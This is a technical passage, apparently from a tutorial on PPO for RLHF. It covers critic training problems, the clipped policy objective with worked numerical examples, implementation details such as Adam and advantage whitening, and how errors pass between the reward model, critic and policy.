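Explained variance is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for a critic that always gives the same prediction. In test runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the critic's learning rate from 10 times the policy's to 20 times increased explained variance from −39 to 0.11. At −39, the variance of the prediction errors is 40 times that of the outcomes, so subtracting the critic's predictions makes the gradient much noisier.

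### Predictions that stay flat

A critic can have high explained variance because it can tell easy prompts from hard ones, even if its predictions hardly change within a response. Such a critic gives little help in locating a mistake.

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared a critic's predictions with direct estimates of the true value. They took 64 responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, cut each one at 19 points, and had the policy continue 128 to 256 times from each cut. The share of correct continuations estimates the true value at that cut. This share often jumped from one cut to the next, while the critic's predictions barely moved and sometimes moved the wrong way. Li and colleagues call this *value flattening*. They also found it in FrozenLake, a small maze game, where it got worse as the maze grew.

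They trace it partly to the loss. With λ = 1 and a single reward R at the end, every position in a response has the same target. Let v₁ to v_T be the critic's predictions and v̄ their average. Each error can be split in two:

v_t − R = (v_t − v̄) + (v̄ − R)

Squaring this and averaging over positions produces a cross term, 2(v̄ − R) times the average of v_t − v̄. That average is zero by definition, which leaves

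(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the response, so the loss penalizes the critic for any change in its prediction. If the critic predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at three points in a response that turns out to be correct, the loss is 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31, where 0.06 is the variance. Predicting 0.5 at all three points would give a loss of only 0.25, even if 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 were the true probabilities of a correct response at those points.

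If the true value at the first point is 0.2, four out of five continuations from there fail, and over enough of them accurate predictions rather than flat ones have the lowest average loss. But most unfinished responses occur only once in training, so the critic is never trained on those other continuations. The second cause Li and colleagues give is that neighboring positions share nearly all their text and produce similar gradients, which tends to make their predictions alike.

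Their remedy is to train the critic on three positions per response, at 30%, 60% and 90% of its length, with a fourth at 95% for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still makes predictions everywhere, and the policy's training does not change. The error in how values changed within a response fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main positions. These are the positions the critic trained on, so the figures may flatter the method somewhat. Its effect on the policy is a more independent test:

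| Model and tests | PPO | PPO with sparse critic training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, seven mathematics tests | 37.6% | 45.6% |
| 4 billion parameters, six general reasoning tests | 52.0% | 59.3% |
| 8 billion parameters, seven mathematics tests | 48.5% | 50.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, six general reasoning tests | 64.4% | 66.4% |

The variance identity cannot fully explain these gains. It holds for any number of positions, so using three only exempts the others from the penalty. When the team placed the three positions at random, the smaller model scored 36.6% on mathematics, slightly below ordinary PPO. Covering the end of the response seems to matter a good deal. Without the extra position at 95%, accuracy fell to 44.1% and the rate of repetitive output rose from 1.1% to 18.3%.

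Flat predictions matter even at λ = 1, because a real batch is finite and the critic's errors do not cancel out within it.

### Cut-off responses and noisy prompts

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different problem with the choice of rollouts for the critic. Trainers often exclude responses that reach the length limit before giving an answer from the policy update, because the score of an incomplete response is weak evidence about the quality of its reasoning. If they also exclude these responses from the critic's training, the critic learns the average reward of finished responses only, and the policy gradient then optimizes that average instead of the average over all responses.

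Suppose one policy finishes 80% of its responses with an average reward of 0.5, and another finishes only 10% but averages 0.9 on those. If unfinished responses earn nothing, the overall averages are 0.40 and 0.09, but the altered objective, which counts only finished responses, ranks the second policy higher. Something similar happened when Zhou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on programming problems. The reward of finished responses improved while the share of unfinished ones approached 100%. Keeping unfinished responses in the critic's training but not in the policy's worked better than removing them from both or keeping them in both.

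Training was still unstable at times, and the team found another cause in the noise of the rewards. For the critic's final layer, the average squared size of the gradient is proportional to

(prediction − true value)² + variance of the reward

If the policy solves a prompt half the time, for a reward of 1 or 0, and the critic's prediction is off by 0.1, the error contributes 0.01 to the expected squared loss and the noise in the reward contributes 0.25. As the critic improves, noise makes up a growing share of its gradient, and the prompts with the most variable rewards dominate each batch. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, which leaves the correct prediction unchanged. They also use moderately small batches for the critic, so that when gradients are clipped, an outlier affects fewer responses.

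Together, these changes improved the best validation scores over ordinary PPO by 14.9% on programming, 2.3% on AIME 2024 and 9.5% on search questions. Of the methods compared, only this one stayed stable on all three tasks, though each result comes from a single run. The others included VAPO, without one of its auxiliary losses, and a version that replaces the critic's squared-error loss with a form of classification. *Start Classifying* (2026) also proposes classification for critics.

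### Critics that reason before they answer

Making a standard critic larger does not seem to help much. Shan and colleagues trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, to predict the results of one frozen policy. All sizes ended with similar errors, and the results varied widely between random seeds.

They suspect that the task can require more steps of computation than a network can do in a single pass. Complexity theory offers some support. Researchers have constructed decision problems whose values are as hard to compute as anything a computer can do in polynomial time, while a transformer can probably solve only easier problems in a single pass. But those problems are artificial, and the theory doesn't show that ordinary mathematics questions are similarly hard.

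Shan and colleagues' *generative critic* takes the problem, the partial solution, and a note with the policy's size and recent success rate. It writes out its reasoning, then gives the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. The critic is fine-tuned on reasoning examples from GPT-5, then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (outcome − prediction)². It predicts the outcome at each segment of the response instead of each token.

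Generative critics had lower errors than standard critics at every size, and larger ones did better. On problems like those in training, the mean squared error fell from 0.067 to 0.053, and on AIME 2024 it fell from 0.052 to 0.025. Given eight possible next segments, the generative critic picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for a standard critic and 12.5% for random guessing.

The policy benefited less. An 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with the generative critic and 50.4% with a standard critic pretrained as in VC-PPO. Each training iteration with the generative critic took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO.

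### Critics with access to the answer

At λ = 1, a baseline can use the reference answer without biasing the gradient. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore give the answer to the critic, but not to the policy, to make prediction easier. They call such a critic *privileged*.

The policies had 4 billion parameters and were trained on mixed reasoning puzzles, Sudoku, and questions about the inputs and outputs of programs. Policies trained with the privileged critic earned the highest reward in every comparison. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where the policy fills in one cell per turn and the privileged critic is given the solved grid. An ordinary critic has to predict whether a half-filled grid can still lead to a solution, which takes much of the work of solving the puzzle.

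For the program questions, the privileged critic received the three other responses to the same prompt and their rewards instead of a reference answer. An ordinary critic did slightly worse on this task than the group's average reward did as a baseline, and the privileged critic did better than both.

The team also tested TETHER, a baseline meant to limit the harm from a poor critic early in training. It is a weighted average of the critic's prediction and the average reward of the other responses in the group. The critic's weight starts at zero and rises if its predictions prove useful on earlier batches. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks in this experiment, but on Sudoku it did worse than the group average alone.

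## The policy update: from sampled responses to a clipped step

The advantages determine which tokens an update makes more likely, but not how far their probabilities should move. Very large steps can ruin the policy, but taking only one small step per batch wastes responses that took a lot of computation to generate. PPO therefore takes several steps on each batch and stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion.

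### The full training loop

Huang and colleagues reproduced the summarization system of Stiennon's team with open models. With their numbers, the training loop outlined earlier looks like this in detail:

1. The policy writes a response of up to 53 tokens to each of 512 prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response.
3. The trainer computes the log probability of every token under the policy and under the reference model.
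4. Each token's reward is −β times the difference between these two log probabilities. The last token also gets the reward model's score.
5. The critic predicts the remaining reward at every token.
6. The trainer uses GAE to turn rewards and predictions into advantages and critic targets.
7. The trainer goes through the batch four times, and each pass ends with one gradient step for the policy and the critic.
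8. The trainer discards the batch, and the updated policy writes the next one.

A run of a million responses takes about 1,950 iterations of this loop and 7,800 gradient steps. During step 7, the trainer recomputes only the policy's log probabilities and the critic's predictions. The batch's tokens, rewards, advantages and original log probabilities stay fixed.

### One response of four tokens

Suppose the policy writes four tokens, the reward model gives the response a score of 1.0, and β is 0.1. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, steps 3 to 6 produce these numbers:

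| Token | Log ratio to reference model | Reward | Critic's prediction | One-step error | Advantage | Critic's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.7 | −0.19 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The advantages are easiest to compute backward from the last token, whose advantage is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.20. The third token's one-step error is −0.05 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.25, and adding 0.95 × 0.20 gives an advantage of 0.44. The other two follow the same way.

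The critic's prediction fell from 0.7 to 0.5 after the second token, so that token's one-step error is negative. Its advantage is still positive because the response turned out better than the critic predicted. The third token gets the largest advantage even though it departs furthest from the reference model. Without the KL penalty, its advantage would have been 0.49.

### The probability ratio

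The policy gradient is an average over the current policy's own responses. After one gradient step, the batch comes from a slightly older policy, π_old, and the trainer has to correct for the difference. For a fixed prefix and any set of advantages A(a),

Σ π(a) · A(a) = Σ π_old(a) · ( π(a)/π_old(a) ) · A(a)

The left side is the average advantage under the new policy. The right side is an average over the old policy's samples, with each sample weighted by the *probability ratio*

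ρ = π(a) / π_old(a)

This reweighting is called *importance sampling*. If the policy is now 1.1 times as likely to generate a token as π_old was, each sample of that token is weighted by 1.1. Since ∇ρ = ρ · ∇log π, the gradient of ρ · A at ρ = 1 is A · ∇log π, the ordinary policy gradient.

The weight corrects for the choice of one token but not for the text around it, which the new policy would also write with a different probability. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in the response. For 500 tokens with a ratio of 1.01 each, that product is about 145, and with a ratio of 0.99 it is about 0.007. Weights that vary this much would make the gradient very noisy, so PPO uses the single-token ratio, which introduces some error.

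Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a limit on this error. It is at most

2 · ξ · T(T − 1) · D²

where ξ is the largest possible absolute reward, T is the number of tokens, and D is the largest *total variation* between the two policies at any prefix. Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. With rewards of at most 1 and 500 tokens, moving 0.1% of the probability at each prefix allows an error of up to 0.5. Moving 1% allows an error of up to 50, which guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, and real errors are usually much smaller, but it explains why PPO needs the two policies to stay close.

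### When the gradient vanishes

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, keep the policies close by changing the objective. For each token, PPO maximizes

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With the usual ε of 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The gradient depends on the ratio and on the sign of the advantage:

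| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Gradient raises the probability | No gradient |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Gradient raises the probability | Gradient lowers the probability |
| Above 1.2 | No gradient | Gradient lowers the probability |

The third token in the example has an advantage of 0.44. At a ratio of 1.1, its term in the objective is 1.1 × 0.44 = 0.484, and a further increase in the token's probability would raise it. At a ratio of 1.3, the unclipped value is 0.572 and the clipped value is 1.2 × 0.44 = 0.528. The objective uses the smaller value, 0.528, which doesn't change if the ratio rises or falls slightly, so the gradient is zero.

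Now suppose the same token's ratio has fallen to 0.7, which can happen through updates for other tokens because all tokens share the same weights. The unclipped value, 0.308, is below the clipped value, 0.352, so the minimum keeps the gradient and the update can reverse the drop. Clipping without the minimum would give no gradient here.

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the whole table into one condition. A token contributes a gradient if

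A · (ρ − 1) ≤ 0 or |ρ − 1| ≤ ε

In words, the ratio has moved against the advantage, or it is still within the range.

In one case in the table, where the advantage is negative and the ratio is far above 1, the term ρ · A has no lower limit and can dominate the update. According to Lambert, the training library verl therefore clips a second time by default, at a ratio of 3.

### How well clipping limits a step

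Clipping removes the incentive to move a probability further, but it doesn't prevent the move. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues note that every ratio equals 1 at the first gradient step on a batch, so nothing is clipped. The size of that step depends entirely on the optimizer and the slope of the objective. When they trained a simulated humanoid robot with PPO, the largest ratios consistently exceeded 1 + ε. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) adds that a clipped token has no gradient to move its probability back. Updates for other tokens can then push that probability even further.

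Limiting the step still made a large difference in the original experiments. Schulman's team compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same objective with no clipping or penalty averaged −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. But the choice of limit may matter less than it appears from these scores. Engstrom's team compared PPO with its predecessor TRPO, which directly constrains the KL divergence of each step, and found that PPO's advantage came mostly from small additions in its code.

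The ratio is also an awkward measure for language models, as Qi and colleagues show with two tokens. Raising one token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping range, though it moves about 1% of the total probability. Lowering another's from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.808, which clipping allows, though it moves 19%. In one of their experiments, most clipped tokens started with probabilities below 0.15, and exempting tokens with probabilities below 0.1 from clipping made training faster.

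They also tested whether language models need a limit, since the learning rates are often as low as one in a million. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable method should eventually solve nearly all of them. Training without a limit collapsed, and at most 0.5% of the updates seemed responsible. These updates had lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 because its advantage was negative. Blocking them was enough to keep training stable.

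Qi's team therefore replaced the test on the ratio with one on how much probability had moved. This version was faster and more stable than GRPO with ordinary clipping in five larger experiments on mathematics. With a learned reward model, it also raised the reward faster in both settings they tried, though a faster rise in a learned reward can include faster over-optimization.

### The per-step limit and the reference penalty

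Clipping and the KL penalty both keep the policy close to another model, but not to the same one.

| | Clipping | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the policy with | The policy that wrote the current batch | The reference model |
| Comparison model changes | With every batch | Never, in standard RLHF |
| Acts through | The policy's loss | The reward |
| Effect | No further gradient for a token past the limit | Each nat of drift costs β points |

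Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.001, and each batch raises it by the full 20% that clipping allows. After 35 batches, less than 2% of the batches in a run like Huang's, the probability is 0.001 × 1.2³⁵ ≈ 0.59, and no ratio has left the permitted range. The ratio goes back to 1 at the start of every batch, so clipping does not limit the total change over many batches. The log ratio to the reference model, which the KL penalty uses, does reflect the total change. It is now 6.4, so at β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.64 points from the reward each time the policy uses the token.

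Over many updates, the KL divergence from the starting policy can grow much larger than the sum of the divergences between successive policies. In robotics, a policy often draws its action from a bell curve. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1, moving its average by 0.2 gives a KL divergence of 0.2²/2 = 0.02 nats, about the size of the first update that Schulman's team plotted for a hopping robot. A hundred such steps in the same direction move the average by 20, which gives a divergence of 20²/2 = 200 nats from the starting policy, while the hundred separate divergences add up to 2 nats.

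Large drift also happens in practice. Huang and colleagues used ε = 0.2 and β = 0.05, yet two of their runs with 1-billion-parameter models ended about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model. These policies ran words together without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". GPT-3.5 judged their summaries better than the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. At 85 nats, the penalty was more than 4 points, but the reward model's scores had risen by more than that. Clipping had limited the individual steps, but the penalty was too weak to stop them from adding up to a large drift.

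The two limits are easy to confuse because the PPO paper also includes a version with a KL penalty. That version replaces clipping, and its best setting scored 0.74 on the robotics tasks, compared with 0.82 for clipping. It measures divergence from π_old, so the reference policy changes with every batch. Its coefficient, also called β, halves when a step's divergence is below two thirds of a target and doubles when it is above one and a half times the target. Ziegler and colleagues' controller instead adjusts β to control the total divergence from the starting model. Even a careful guide to their code, Huang and colleagues' *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), describes this controller as measuring from "the previous policy".

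### Why the trainer needs fresh responses

Reusing a batch saves generation time, but each pass makes the batch less representative of the policy. The advantages describe how well π_old would have continued after each token, and the trainer does not recompute them between passes. The batch may also contain few examples of the responses the updated policy is most likely to generate. Suppose π_old generated a certain opening 0.1% of the time for a prompt, and the new policy generates it 20% of the time. In batches of 512 old responses to that prompt, the opening would appear about once every two batches, with a weight of 200.

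Lambert says in *Lecture 4* that two to six passes are typical and warns that beyond about six, the policy has moved too far from its data. With one pass and one gradient step per batch, the ratio is always 1, so clipping never acts and PPO is an ordinary policy gradient with a critic. Many trainers split each batch into smaller parts and take a step on each, so clipping can begin during the first pass.

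Lambert suggests tracking the share of tokens that are clipped and considers 5% to 30% healthy. This range is only a rough guide. When Huang's team ran OpenAI's original code, PPO was clipping about 0.5% of tokens after two epochs of training.

*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) separates two uses of π_old in the objective. The first is to correct for where the data came from, which requires the policy that generated the data. The second is to serve as the starting point for limiting the step, and any recent policy works for this. PPO deteriorated quickly on data from several iterations earlier, but using a newer policy to limit the step prevented this.

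In language model training, the software that generates responses quickly is usually separate from the software that trains the policy, and the two can give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. Many trainers therefore recompute the old log probabilities with the training software and measure each step from those. When Qi and colleagues made this change to a stable method, the gap between the two programs' probabilities grew and training collapsed. This does not directly conflict with the result from Hilton's team, which dealt with old weights rather than different arithmetic with the same weights. Measuring from the generation software's original probabilities also avoids the recomputation, which Qi's team estimated at about 25% of training compute.

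### Implementation details that affect the result

Two policies trained with the same formulas can behave quite differently because of choices that papers barely mention. Huang and colleagues documented many of these choices in a 2023 study that reproduced the code of Ziegler's team and in a 2024 study of summarization.

Trainers process responses in blocks of equal length and fill out shorter responses with *padding* tokens, which the loss ignores. A common shortcut is to use the end-of-text token as padding. During supervised fine-tuning, this makes the loss ignore the real end-of-text token too, so the model never learns to stop. The 2024 study used a separate padding token, and its models reliably learned to end their summaries.

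The reward model's output is meaningful only at the end of a finished response, so the trainer gave a score of −1 to any summary that reached the length limit without an end-of-text token. This discourages unfinished summaries only if finished ones usually score higher than −1. The study includes two summaries from a supervised model that scored −3.4 and −4.0, so a fixed −1 could at first reward some policies for failing to finish.

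The ratio also has to start at 1, so both studies turned off *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and makes the same model give a token different probabilities each time. The 2023 study also divided the model's raw outputs by the sampling temperature before computing log probabilities, to match how the policy had chosen its tokens. In an informal test without this step, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

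#### Adam

The clearest measurements concern Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by almost nothing. PyTorch and TensorFlow add this constant at different points in the calculation. With the same setting, it is effectively about 30 times smaller in PyTorch at the first step, so early updates can be much larger. Huang's team gave three versions the same responses and rewards and compared them after two epochs of training:

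| | OpenAI's TensorFlow code | PyTorch's Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Share of tokens clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Approximate KL from the old policy, in nats | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |

All three used a clip range of 0.2, and each had some ratios that fell outside it. The smallest GPT-2 model performed about equally well with either formula. With PyTorch's version, the largest, GPT-2 XL, had sharp early jumps in KL divergence, and one run reached 17.5 nats when the target was 6.

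#### Whitening

Before the policy update, most PPO code *whitens* the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This keeps the size of the update similar from batch to batch, but it can change an advantage's sign. If the four-token response were the whole batch, its advantages of 0.30, 0.23, 0.44 and 0.20 would become 0.06, −0.68, 1.60 and −0.98, and the update would make the second and fourth tokens less likely. In a real batch, the mean covers thousands of tokens and is close to zero when the critic is accurate.

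Neither study tested PPO without advantage whitening. The 2024 study tested whitening the rewards, which divides them by their standard deviation but keeps their average. Policies trained this way wrote shorter summaries, which the judge preferred less often. Among summaries of similar length, the difference in preference largely disappeared.

#### Value clipping

The critic often has a clipping rule of its own. Its loss is the larger of two squared errors:

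max( (V − target)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − target)² )

For the first token in the example, the critic's old prediction is 0.6 and its target is 0.90. If its prediction rises to 0.85 during the passes, the squared error is about 0.0025 for the new prediction and 0.01 for the clipped value of 0.8. The loss uses the larger error, which no longer depends on the prediction, so the critic stops learning from this token until the next batch.

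Here, a range of 0.2 is 0.2 reward points rather than a proportion. If a critic starts from the reward model described earlier, its first output is 5.52 points from the final score, and closing that gap in moves of 0.2 would take 28 batches.

The evidence that value clipping helps is weak. Huang's team included it to match OpenAI's code and did not test removing it. Engstrom's team trained robots with every combination of four additions to PPO, including value clipping. The team found that reward scaling, a decreasing learning rate and network initialization each had a significant effect on the results, but did not list value clipping as having one.

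## How errors pass between the reward model, the critic and the policy

The reward model, critic and policy have different training problems, but each depends on another's output. The table lists these dependencies for ordinary RLHF, with a frozen reward model and the KL penalty in the reward.

| From | To | What passes | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Critic | The final score in the critic's target | The critic learns to predict the wrong score |
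| Policy | Reward model | The responses to score | Scores become unreliable on unfamiliar text |
| Policy | Critic | Unfinished responses, and the odds of each way of finishing them | Predictions describe an older policy |
| Policy and reference model | Critic | The KL penalties still to come | Predictions are too high while the policy drifts away |
| Critic | Policy | The sign and size of each token's update | The update reinforces the wrong tokens |

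The reward model's weights are fixed in this loop, so its errors persist. The critic's errors tend to shrink because every batch provides new targets.

An accurate critic can hide the reward model's errors. Suppose the reward model scores any response that begins with "Great question!" half a point too high. At first the policy rarely produces this opening, so the critic's predictions don't include the bonus, and the opening gets an advantage of about +0.5. Eventually the policy begins nearly every response this way, and the critic's predictions include the bonus. Advantages return to about zero and the critic's loss is low, so neither reveals the error. Any other opening now gets an advantage of about −0.5, which keeps the policy using "Great question!"

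### The KL penalty in the critic's target

When the KL penalty is part of the reward, the critic has to predict every penalty that the policy has yet to incur. Without discounting, the correct prediction is

V(s_t) = E[ final score | s_t ] − β · KL( π(rest | s_t) ‖ π_ref(rest | s_t) )

The last term is β times the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's distributions over the rest of the response. So the critic has to predict how far the policy will diverge from the reference model as well as how good the finished response will be.

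For example, suppose every response to a prompt scores 2.0, has 50 tokens, and diverges from the reference model by 20 nats, spread evenly across the tokens. At β = 0.05, the penalties add up to 1.0. The correct prediction rises from 1.0 at the first token to 1.5 halfway through and 1.98 at the last token because fewer penalties remain, even though nothing has turned out better than expected.

If the policy drifts to 30 nats, the critic's first prediction should drop to 0.5, even if the scores stay the same. If the policy stays at 20 nats but β doubles, the prediction should drop to 0. Ziegler's controller changes β by at most 2% per update, which would move this target by only 0.02 points, so the critic has time to adjust.

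Huang and colleagues published the logged rewards for one summary. The end-of-text token received the reward model's score of 4.50, and every other token received only its KL penalty. In their run where the KL divergence reached about 85 nats, the critic had to predict penalties totaling more than 4 points at the first token. Moving the penalty from the reward to the loss leaves the critic with only the score to predict.

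### A critic that is out of date

The four-token response from the earlier example scored 1.0. Suppose a trainer leaves the critic unchanged but replaces the reward model with one that gives this and similar responses 2.0.

| Token | Critic's prediction | Advantage at score 1.0 | Advantage at score 2.0 | Whitened, score 1.0 | Whitened, score 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 0.06 | −0.63 |
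| 2 | 0.7 | 0.23 | 1.13 | −0.68 | −0.86 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.39 | 1.60 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.20 | −0.98 | −0.18 |

The critic's predictions are still based on the old scores, so before whitening, the update strongly reinforces every token, even the second, after which the critic's prediction fell. Yet the response is no better than its alternatives, which would also score about 2.0 now.

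This offset would nearly cancel, like other baseline errors, if it were averaged over every response the policy might write. But a batch contains only a few responses to each prompt, so the update makes the policy more likely to repeat the ones it happened to write.

Whitening returns the average advantage to zero and the update to its usual size. The third token stands out again. But the last token's advantage changes from −0.98 to −0.18 because, with λ = 0.95, the extra point added 1.00 to the last token's advantage and only 0.86 to the first token's.

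The unevenness is worse in long responses. In a 100-token response, the extra point adds 1.00 at the last token, 0.006 at the first and about 0.2 on average. Subtracting that average leaves the last 32 tokens with too much credit and the first 68 with too little.

Whitening also subtracts one average from the whole batch. Suppose half the prompts are about cooking and half about programming, and the new reward model scores cooking answers 2 points higher. At λ = 1, whitening subtracts 1 point from everything. The update then makes nearly any cooking answer more likely and nearly any programming answer less likely, until the critic learns the difference.

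Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, describe another drawback of whitening. It made their training much more stable by keeping the size of the gradients steady when the reward model's scores fluctuated. Normalizing the scores with a moving average had not worked, and those runs often diverged suddenly. But once the scores stopped rising, the whitened runs' gradients stayed just as large and became chaotic, and the policy slowly got worse. This would be expected if most of the remaining differences between advantages are noise, because whitening scales them up to the usual size. Kutalev and Markoff suggest stopping early or lowering the learning rate.

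### When the policy outruns the reward model

A reward model can be inaccurate on the policy's responses even before reinforcement learning starts. Kutalev and Markoff first trained one on responses from other language models, including GPT-4, Llama and Mistral. It agreed with human assessors on only 56% of response pairs from their own model.

They then balanced the training data so that the longer response was better in half the pairs. When the shorter summary was better, the new reward model chose correctly in 59% of test pairs from the same dataset but in only 34% of pairs from their own model, which suggests that it still relied heavily on length.

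During training, the policy's outputs move further from the text the reward model was trained on, and the direct remedy is to collect new comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a run. They collected labels faster at the beginning, with three quarters of the additional labels scheduled by the halfway point. Each time, they started from the original language model with a new final layer and trained for one pass over all the labels collected so far. They also rescaled each new reward model's scores to the same mean and variance on the original model's responses, which should reduce sudden offsets like the one above.

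The 71% preference for the retrained version's Reddit summaries, mentioned earlier, comes from the paper's introduction, but its table of human evaluations gives 64% for Reddit and 65% for news articles. There was no such gain on the style tasks, where the retrained version won 50% of comparisons for positive sentiment and 52% for descriptive writing.

Even the gain on summaries is uncertain, because differences between runs were large. In the same evaluations, labelers preferred a Reddit summarizer trained with 30,000 labels 60% of the time over one trained with 60,000. More labels should not make the summaries worse, so random variation alone can probably produce a preference rate almost as high as 64%.

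Retraining also made the system harder to run. A bug in the labeling, the reward model or the policy training could stop all three. Quality control was harder too, because some of a careless labeler's judgments could reach the reward model before anyone noticed. Ziegler's team thought some labelers had used copying as a quick test of accuracy, and the team didn't catch this in time. Fresh comparisons can correct a reward model on new kinds of text, but they also pass on the labelers' mistakes.

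The team concluded that it would be better to work in batches, by collecting comparisons, training the reward model, freezing it while the policy trains, and then collecting comparisons of the new policy's responses.

### Retraining without new labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the original comparisons. They point out that more data from the SFT model cannot fully solve the problem. When a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the best approximation for the SFT model's responses is generally not the best one for the current policy's responses.

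Their method gives more weight to comparisons of responses that the current policy is likely to write. The weight of each comparison is

w = [ π(chosen) · π(rejected) ] / [ π_SFT(chosen) · π_SFT(rejected) ]

This is importance sampling again, applied to the reward model instead of the policy. As the number of comparisons grows, the reward model provably approaches the best available one for the current policy, provided the weights have an upper limit. Part of the error bound is proportional to that limit divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. A limit ten times higher therefore requires a hundred times as many comparisons to keep this part the same.

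In their language experiments, the team retrained the reward model between rounds of PPO, each of which used 100,000 responses. Each time, they also reset the critic and the optimizer, whose stored information described the old reward. The KL penalty then measured divergence from the latest policy instead of the SFT model, since the new reward model was supposed to be accurate near that policy.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model labeled the data and evaluated the results in place of human judges. The table shows the share of responses that it rated above the reference responses.

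| Policy and task | Ordinary training | With two retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries (three runs) | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries, with GRPO | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries, but the reweighting may not be the main cause. In a separate test with single runs of the 1-billion-parameter model, Ackermann and colleagues added parts of the method to PPO:

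| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with the critic and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, one retraining | 68.6% |
| Full method, two retrainings | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for most of the improvement, even with the original reward model. The weights used in the language experiments were also almost equal, because the team raised the raw weights, which vary enormously, to the power 0.001. If the policy has become e²⁰ times as likely to write each of two responses, the raw weight is e⁴⁰, but the adjusted weight is about 1.04. Comparing this method with unweighted retraining that keeps the resets would show how much the weights contribute.

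Ackermann's team also tried retraining more often, after every 25,000 or 50,000 responses, but retraining after every 100,000 worked best. The team suspects that the critic is the cause, because its predictions are poor just after each reset and the policy still trains on them.

### Treating the two problems as one

Ordinary retraining treats the latest batch of responses as given. But the reward model influenced the policy that wrote them, so changing the reward model would also change the responses. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, write this as a *bilevel* problem, meaning an optimization problem with another one inside it. With φ for the reward model's weights, the goal is to maximize

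E[ log probability that the reward model gives to the labeler's choice ], over pairs written by π*_φ

where π*_φ is the best policy for reward model φ. The gradient has an additional term for the way π*_φ changes with φ. Computing this term exactly requires the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per policy weight. For a billion weights, that matrix has 10¹⁸ entries.

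Chakraborty and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training episodes. The proof assumes that each reward model has a single best set of policy weights, which is unrealistic for a large neural network. In simulated robotics tasks, their algorithm needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods, but they did not test it on language models. As a side effect of the objective, a reward model can improve its predictions by leading the policy to write pairs in which the better response is obvious.

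Other analyses make different simplifications. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes guarantees for an online method that compares two responses from the current policy at each step and refits the reward to all comparisons so far. The guarantees assume linear function approximation, in which learning only adjusts the weights on fixed features. *On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization* (2024) allows neural networks and proves that the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows as ε^(−7/2), so halving the error takes about 11 times as many samples.

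### Warning signs

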